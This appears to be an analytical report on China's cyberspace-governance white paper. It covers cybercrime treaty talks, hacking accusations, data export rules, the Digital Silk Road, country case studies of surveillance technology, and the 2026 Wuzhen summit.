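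The white paper contains no such offence; the SCIO asked only for cooperation to "counter fake online information". In China's own campaigns, officials investigated tens of thousands of people for rumours in a single year, which shows how widely a government could use such an offence. Russia's draft also covers extremism and public disorder. The EU wants any new offences to be narrow and specific to cyberspace, and Britain wants proof that existing treaties leave a gap. The US considers a protocol premature while the convention is not in force, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. The next meeting is in January 2027.

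### Rules for state conduct, and the hacking charges

The SCIO opposes "any form of arms race in cyberspace" and the use of information technology to damage other countries' critical infrastructure or steal their data. The foreign ministry's earlier promise to speed up the building of a "cyber force" is in tension with this position. China could reply that it needs a defence as long as others can attack it, but its rivals say the same, and this reasoning on both sides is enough to produce an arms race.

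China's most specific charge is that the US government carries out cyber attacks and cyber theft. The two governments have continued to trade such accusations. On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized, with court approval, domains belonging to two hacking platforms. According to CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026), the department said that a China-based firm ran the platforms and that its clients included China's civilian intelligence agency and military.

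The foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian answered the next day that the US statement lacked factual evidence. Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026) quotes Lin calling the United States "the world's biggest hacking and surveillance empire". Lin also accused the US National Security Agency of infiltrating China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time, to prepare for future sabotage. The charge dates from October 2025, when China's Ministry of State Security said it had solid evidence, according to Feng's *China rejects US cyber smear* (2026).

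A judge had to approve the seizures in the American case, which provided at least one outside check, though approval requires much less proof than a conviction. The Chinese case comes from an intelligence ministry describing its own findings. China's broader claim is better supported, because the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed American surveillance of foreign governments and companies on an enormous scale. They did not establish a comparable American practice of stealing trade secrets for domestic firms, which is the core of the US complaint against China. The SCIO's phrase "cyber theft" does not clearly distinguish between the two practices.

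At the UN, governments have agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour online, such as not damaging critical infrastructure. Cyber sovereignty is not among them. EU Cyber Direct notes that China has repeatedly proposed additional norms on sovereignty without success and also tries to reinterpret the agreed ones. Since 2013, governments have accepted that sovereignty applies to their conduct online and to infrastructure on their territory, but they disagree about what follows from that.

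A UN working group finished four years of talks on these issues on 11 July 2025. Its main result, according to Meyer (2026) in *Global Cyber Security*, was the first permanent UN mechanism on the subject, now called the Global Mechanism. This suits China, which has long wanted such talks at the UN. But the group's report kept the norms non-binding, according to IISD, a Canadian think tank, so it sets no penalty for the conduct that Beijing and Washington accuse each other of.

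Delegates spent part of the mechanism's first substantive session, in July 2026, on procedure. South Korea and Germany wanted its thematic groups to concentrate on ransomware and critical infrastructure. China replied that either all states must agree on the topics or each may raise what it likes, and that letting the chair pick the most popular ones would amount to a vote. The Chinese delegate defended consensus as the long-standing practice in this field, according to the United Nations transcript. Consensus protects small states as well as large ones, but it also lets any one country block the rest. Kiribati's delegate worried about losing months to procedure, a particular problem for a country with few diplomats. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the groups' first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026.

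### Data: free flow and export controls

The SCIO supports "the safe and free flow of data across borders" in the seventh proposal, but in Chapter III it makes cooperation conditional on keeping personal information and "important data" secure.

Chinese law set demanding conditions for sending data abroad. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and important data in China and to pass a security assessment before exporting them. Two laws of 2021, on data security and personal information, extended controls to other companies. The Data Security Law also forbids people in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. From September 2022, two months before the white paper, the Cyberspace Administration of China required an assessment before a company could export personal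 information if it handled data on more than a million people. It also required one if the company had exported the personal information of 100,000 people, or sensitive data on 10,000, since the start of the previous year. Officials defined "important data" so loosely that many companies could not tell whether they held any.

The international agreements that the SCIO cites did little to open these channels. China launched the Global Data Security Initiative in September 2020, a month after Washington expanded its "Clean Network" programme to keep Chinese suppliers out of American networks. China then issued joint initiatives with the Arab League in March 2021 and with five Central Asian countries in June 2022. These are political statements, mainly about protecting data from foreign governments. In its submission for the Compact, China repeated their core demands that companies should not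 install backdoors and that states should not obtain data located in another country through companies without that country's permission. The second demand conflicts with the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities order providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they hold abroad.

Praising the free flow of data is in tension with requiring official clearance to export it. Other governments also restrict data transfers: EU law limits transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection, and since April 2025 a US Justice Department rule has limited transfers of bulk sensitive data to China. The SCIO describes China's aim as a "reasonable balance" between security and flow, which most governments would also claim. But companies in China had more cause for complaint than these similarities suggest, because the rules covered broad categories of data and the regulator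 had wide discretion.

In March 2024, the CAC relaxed its rules on sending data abroad, removing much of what had worried foreign companies. It exempted companies that export ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people a year, along with transfers needed for purposes such as flight bookings, online purchases and managing staff. For most companies, the threshold for a full assessment of ordinary personal data rose to a million people. Companies could also assume that their data was not "important" unless the authorities had told them or publicly announced that it was. At the white paper's launch sixteen months earlier, Qi Xiaoxia had said foreign companies had no need to worry about tighter rules.

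China promoted its new message internationally in November 2024, when it released the Global Cross-border Data Flow Cooperation Initiative at Wuzhen. The non-binding initiative encourages governments to let data move for ordinary business while leaving each free to protect its national security. In July 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was still calling for "global principles and norms governing cross-border data flows". A UN working group on data governance, which grew out of the Global Digital Compact, is due to deliver its final report by 2027.

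## How it was presented to foreign and Global South audiences, and with what effect

China needs other governments' votes to change anything at the UN, and most UN members are developing countries. The SCIO wrote much of the white paper for them. The paper calls China "the world's largest developing country", describes how the internet helped reduce poverty there, and promises poorer countries a larger say in writing the rules. It is hard to tell whether this worked, because foreign officials can attend China's conferences, repeat its phrases or buy its equipment without adopting its rules.

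### The offer to developing countries

The SCIO presents China's poverty programme as evidence that China, having connected its own poor villages, knows how to connect those in other countries. Its best example from abroad is RuralStar, a small mobile base station that fits on a wooden pole, has its own power supply and uses little electricity. An ordinary tower can cost more than a remote village's phone bills will ever repay, so the village may get a signal only if a cheaper station is available. The SCIO credits RuralStar to "a Chinese firm" without naming Huawei, and doesn't say how many stations are in use.

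Chinese companies also helped South Africa set up Africa's first commercial 5G network and first 5G laboratory, according to the SCIO, and China provided "financing support" for IT projects in other African countries. The SCIO seldom says whether a project was a gift, a loan or an ordinary sale.

On trade, China had set up e-commerce talks with 23 countries since 2016 under the name Silk Road e-commerce. In 2020 it added the Silk Road Cloud Lecture, live-streamed classes for traders and officials, with 51 sessions and more than 6,000 trainees. The SCIO reports that Rwandan coffee, Argentine juice and Chilean wine became hits with online shoppers, and that sales at one shopping festival rose "by as much as 50 percent" for 18 African countries. That figure is a maximum, and the SCIO gives no amounts in yuan, so sales may have started very low. The festival could also have raised sales without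 the lectures.

For Arab countries, the SCIO lists a joint digital library in Chinese and Arabic and a series of online trade expos, besides the data security initiative with the Arab League.

The White Paper devotes a panel to the China-Africa Internet Development and Cooperation Forum, held by video on 24 August 2021. About 100 people took part, from the African Union and 14 African countries, roughly a quarter of the continent's states. The Chinese side presented its initiative on a shared future in cyberspace and invited African countries to support it. The SCIO writes that the African representatives "responded in a positive manner", but it records no signatures. The only signed document it mentions is a memorandum between China's computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, and its counterpart in Benin.

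### Russia, Europe and the United States

The SCIO writes most warmly about Russia. It places internet cooperation within a "comprehensive strategic partnership" and cites agreements between the two heads of state, a 2015 accord on information security, and five joint forums on internet media. Its account of Europe is businesslike, describing talks as "pragmatic and constructive" and reporting four meetings of one expert group and eight of a joint taskforce.

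The white paper's passage on the United States opens with "equality and mutual respect", soon turns to "misguided China policies" and the hacking charge, and ends with a promise of "independence and self-reliance". The SCIO keeps this dispute to a few lines, so governments that also work with Washington can welcome the rest of the chapter.

### How the text travelled

The SCIO put the English version online on the day of the launch. According to a note by Cary, Xinhua's channel New China TV streamed the press conference live on YouTube, which is blocked in China. State media followed with summaries in English. They can also reach readers of other languages through People's Daily Online, which has editions in Swahili, Urdu, Arabic, Spanish and about a dozen other languages.

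Some foreign outlets reprinted the material with little change. In Kenya, Capital FM published *The philosophy behind China's Cyberspace initiatives* under the heading "Focus on China". Nearly every sentence comes from the white paper. The article even keeps the SCIO's "we", so the Nairobi broadcaster seems to be telling its own audience that "we should leverage the role of the United Nations". One change replaces the SCIO's praise for the Communist Party's commitment to human progress with praise for China's. Capital FM does not say who supplied the article or whether anyone paid for it. It could have come through a content-sharing deal, or an editor could simply have needed copy.

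In Pakistan, Technology Times ran a similar summary and credited it to CGTN. Neither article quotes a local expert or a critic. Reprints like these are evidence of distribution, but not of how many people read or believed the text.

### Equipment and the Digital Silk Road

Sales of Chinese equipment are the most visible sign of China's digital influence and the one least attributable to the white paper. They are usually labelled the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative. *The Digital Silk Road between National Rhetoric and Provincial Ambitions*, an article in The China Quarterly, traces the idea to 56 words about cables and satellites in a 5,598-word policy document from 2015. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) described the Digital Silk Road as mostly a brand for almost any telecoms or data business that Chinese companies did abroad, less coordinated than Beijing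 projected and foreign observers feared. Thibaut (2026), in *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road*, largely agrees, writing that Beijing sets broad priorities while companies choose and run the projects, and that some companies attach the label to deals they already had.

Thibaut's dates also weaken any claim that African customers bought the equipment because of the slogan. Huawei and its rival ZTE turned to Africa in the early 2000s, when they were struggling to enter Western markets. By 2021, Huawei had built half of the continent's 3G networks and roughly 70% of its 4G networks. Xi did not introduce the community in cyberspace until December 2015, when many of these customers had already been buying for years, probably because of price and financing.

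Buyers still give practical reasons for choosing Chinese technology. Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google scientist in Uganda, built a farming-advice system on an Alibaba model because it handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to customise, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026).

A purchase can still have political consequences. Chinese firms increasingly sell networks, cloud services and applications together, Thibaut reports. Once a government has one of these, the easiest option is to buy the next from the same supplier, and each addition makes switching more expensive. Chen and Gao (2024), in *Norm diffusion in cyber governance*, give an example from Africa, where Huawei published a white paper with the African Telecommunications Union in 2022 to guide the continent's adoption of IPv6. Technical standards can follow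 equipment fairly directly, whereas a censorship law also requires a government that wants one.

### Cary's country cases

Cary argues that China targets such governments. In Cary's view, it offers friendly rulers "political security", meaning tools to censor the internet and monitor dissidents, and in return protects its access to minerals and possible military bases. The evidence comes mainly from press reports and leaked documents.

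Cary's main case is the Solomon Islands. A draft security agreement with China leaked in March 2022. In August the ruling party introduced a bill to postpone the next election, and soon afterwards the government announced it would buy 161 Huawei mobile towers with Chinese state financing. Police officers went to China for training in October, and an agreement on cybersecurity and policing followed in 2023.

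Cary writes that Solomon Islands "agreed to host" a Chinese naval base. The government denied it, and Cary mentions that even opposition leaders advised caution about the claim. The towers could help the authorities watch their critics, though Cary cites no instance of this. After the April 2024 election, Prime Minister Manasseh Sogavare gave way to a party colleague. The case is good evidence of a closer relationship with Beijing, but it does little to show that Chinese technology kept anyone in power.

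The Russian case is stronger evidence of the transfer of methods. Leaked documents obtained by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty describe meetings in 2017 and 2019 at which Russian officials and the CAC discussed how to restrict virtual private networks, messaging apps and online content. The Russians asked to send a team to China to study its internet filtering system, the Great Firewall. But Moscow had promoted state control of the internet at the UN for years, so China did not need to persuade it. Cary accepts the general point, writing that "the causality is reversed" because authoritarian governments deploy the systems first, without China having to win them over to a new order.

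The other cases are thinner.

| Country | What Cary reports | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda | Huawei technicians helped security services track the government's opponents | A 2019 Wall Street Journal investigation, whose findings Huawei rejected |
| United Arab Emirates | Chinese intelligence officers took part in state cyber programmes, including hacking | One unnamed source |
| Cuba | The government signed a cybersecurity agreement with China in 2023 | A Cuban news agency; the contents are secret |
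| Pakistan | It is the country most likely to support the concept | A chart that sets democracy scores against a measure of Chinese technological influence |

The Pakistani result is a prediction from two indexes and does not measure support. Secrecy is part of why the paper's effect is hard to measure. The SCIO says that CNCERT has partnerships with 274 response teams in 81 countries and territories, but when Cary asked for records of them, CNCERT referred Cary to its home page.

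### Do other countries adopt China's rules?

Researchers studying China's influence on rules have learned more about what Beijing wants than about what other governments do. In *Discourse and Norms along China's Digital Silk Road*, published by the National Bureau of Asian Research, Carrozza (2025) analysed a wide range of Chinese-language texts and found that official writers present the Digital Silk Road as a way to connect countries and to promote cyber sovereignty against Western models. Carrozza concludes that the Digital Silk Road fosters dependence on Chinese technology and "may facilitate digital authoritarianism".

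Texts from Beijing are good evidence of intentions but can't establish what happened in Phnom Penh or Nairobi. Carrozza's own institute, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, acknowledges in *Shaping the Digital World Order*, a description of Carrozza's project on Southeast Asia, that "we lack fundamental insights" into the consequences for the countries that receive the technology.

To study how China spreads its ideas, Chen and Gao reviewed official documents from 2010 to 2023 and interviewed Chinese officials and experts in July 2023. They found that China mainly uses persuasion, through regional groups, new initiatives and conferences such as Wuzhen, and rewards, such as infrastructure and training. China had some success among like-minded governments. In 2012 the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization endorsed state sovereignty in the "information space", and in 2022 the BRICS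 countries, then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, backed a leading role for the UN in internet governance.

Results elsewhere were poorer. Most Western states rejected a code of conduct that China, Russia and other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation took to the UN in 2011. Chen and Gao cite critics who say many of China's bilateral memorandums are ceremonial. An official at China's industry ministry told them that "China is still learning the rules" at the ITU, the UN body where China is supposed to have the most influence. Chen and Gao conclude that China's promotion of its norms has not automatically led other countries to adopt them, and that its ability to transform global cyber governance remains modest.

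Chen and Gao deliberately excluded cases in which a government copies another on its own initiative, so their study misses what may be the most common way censorship laws spread. In *Community of Shared Future in Cyberspace*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Party terms, Parete says that countries receiving Chinese infrastructure funding have implemented parts of Beijing's framework, but does not name any law they copied.

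A report by the advocacy group Article 19 links Chinese partnerships in Cambodia, Malaysia, Nepal and Thailand to the rise of "digital repression", according to Tech Policy Press' *Understanding the Digital Silk Road*. By contrast, Xinhua's *我国积极推动全球互联网发展治理迈向更高水平* (2026) reports that farmers in Cambodia's Takeo province who joined a Chinese-backed smart farming scheme raised their annual income per hectare from about $1,000 to more than $3,000. Both accounts could be true, since a government can support prawn farmers while restricting bloggers.

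Researchers from the receiving countries have contributed little to this debate. Carrozza read Chinese texts, Chen and Gao interviewed people in China, and Cary relied largely on the press. None of them set out to ask African, Latin American or Southeast Asian regulators why they chose as they did. Their reasons matter because some of the apparent agreement may come from China adapting to its audience. Thibaut observes that Chinese positions gain legitimacy at the UN by "consciously reflecting developing country priorities", such as training and infrastructure. A government that votes with China on these issues may be voting for what it already wanted.

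### "Never forced"

China's standard reply to its critics is that it respects each country's right to choose. On the day of the launch, Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University, went further, telling Global Times that unlike the United States, China "has never forced the export" of its way of governing cyberspace, and that countries that learn from it do so for mutual benefit.

The evidence mostly supports the narrow claim. Chen and Gao found few signs that China uses threats or penalties to spread its rules. They contrast this with the EU, which can fine companies up to 4 percent of their global turnover for breaking its data protection law.

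Critics reply that a free choice can become hard to reverse. Parete writes of "digital dependencies", and Cary argues that a government that relies on China for its political survival "is in no position to oppose it". However, countries can also depend on suppliers of non-Chinese technology, and such dependence does not determine their laws. South Africa still has independent courts and a free press, although Chinese companies helped to build its first 5G network.

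The objection about control at home is harder to answer. Cyber sovereignty leaves governments free to decide whether to buy surveillance tools, without asking the people who will be watched. The SCIO's promise not to interfere in other countries' affairs does not protect those people, and a government that abuses the tools can cite the same principle against foreign criticism.

### Wuzhen, November 2026

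On 3 November 2026, as the Wuzhen summit opened, Xinhua declared that the community in cyberspace had grown from a Chinese initiative into an "international consensus". Attendance did grow. About 1,800 guests came from 138 countries and regions, while WIPO's *Director General Daren Tang Extended Congratulations via Video* (2025) put the previous year's figures at over 1,600 guests from more than 130. Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026) reported that Premier Li Qiang spoke at the opening and that ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries held their own meeting.

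The summit's guests were too varied for their attendance to count as support for cyber sovereignty. Yolanda Díaz, Spain's second deputy prime minister, said the summit "showcases a way of common governance". Nii Quaynor, a Ghanaian internet pioneer who once sat on ICANN's board, told the audience that "openness is strength, not weakness". IBM and AMD were among the companies that won awards. Joining the World Internet Conference as a member takes more commitment than attending the summit in Wuzhen. By June 2023, it had 110 members from only 23 countries and regions, according to Chen and Gao.

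The UN's presence did not decide much either. Li Junhua, its under-secretary-general for economic and social affairs, spoke in 2026. In *Opening Ceremony 2025 World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit*, Li (2025) had urged participants to contribute their ideas to the UN's review of internet governance, which then mostly upheld the multistakeholder model.

Foreign officials sometimes repeat the slogan. After a meeting in Wuzhen in 2024, Chinese state media reported that Vietnam's deputy prime minister, Le Thanh Long, "highly identifies with the concept". Parete takes this as a sign that Beijing wants to make its vocabulary normal abroad. That is a fair reading of Beijing's aim, but the evidence is a polite remark by a guest, as reported by the host country's media.

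Signatures would be better evidence, but Cary found no public list of states that support the concept. The closest equivalent is a 2017 initiative on the digital economy, in which Laos, Saudi Arabia, Serbia, Thailand, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates joined China in seeking a "shared future" and respect for each country's own path. The World AI Cooperation Organization has 38 founding members, which suggests that Beijing can collect signatures when it has a treaty to offer.

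The organisers at Wuzhen still rely on texts that do not require participants' formal agreement. A forum on cyberspace cooperation, with speakers from Cape Verde and Tajikistan, ended with a chair's statement, according to the World Internet Conference's *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会全球治理倡议网络空间合作论坛举行* (2026).

The organisers also presented 11 "outstanding cases" of building the community. In one, an official from Nigeria's Rural Electrification Agency described 900 solar mini-grids and 500 communities that now have both electricity and internet access. *11项"携手构建网络空间命运共同体"精品案例发布 共建美好数字未来* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) mentions no Chinese involvement in the scheme. Another is a Red Cross project for a digital emblem to protect hospitals from cyber attack, which governments had encouraged at a Red Cross conference in 2024. Both projects are worthwhile, but people could have started them without hearing of Xi's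 concept, so counting them as responses to it overstates its influence.

The summit's main new initiative was a "joint building plan" for the concept, which will support research, events and publishing. People's Daily's *开源开放 共建共享* (2026) reports that Liang Hao, the conference's executive deputy secretary-general, explained who may apply and how the organisers will assess proposals, but it gives no funding figures. If the support includes grants to foreign scholars and publishers, it will be harder to tell whether a favourable paper from abroad reflects its author's own judgement.
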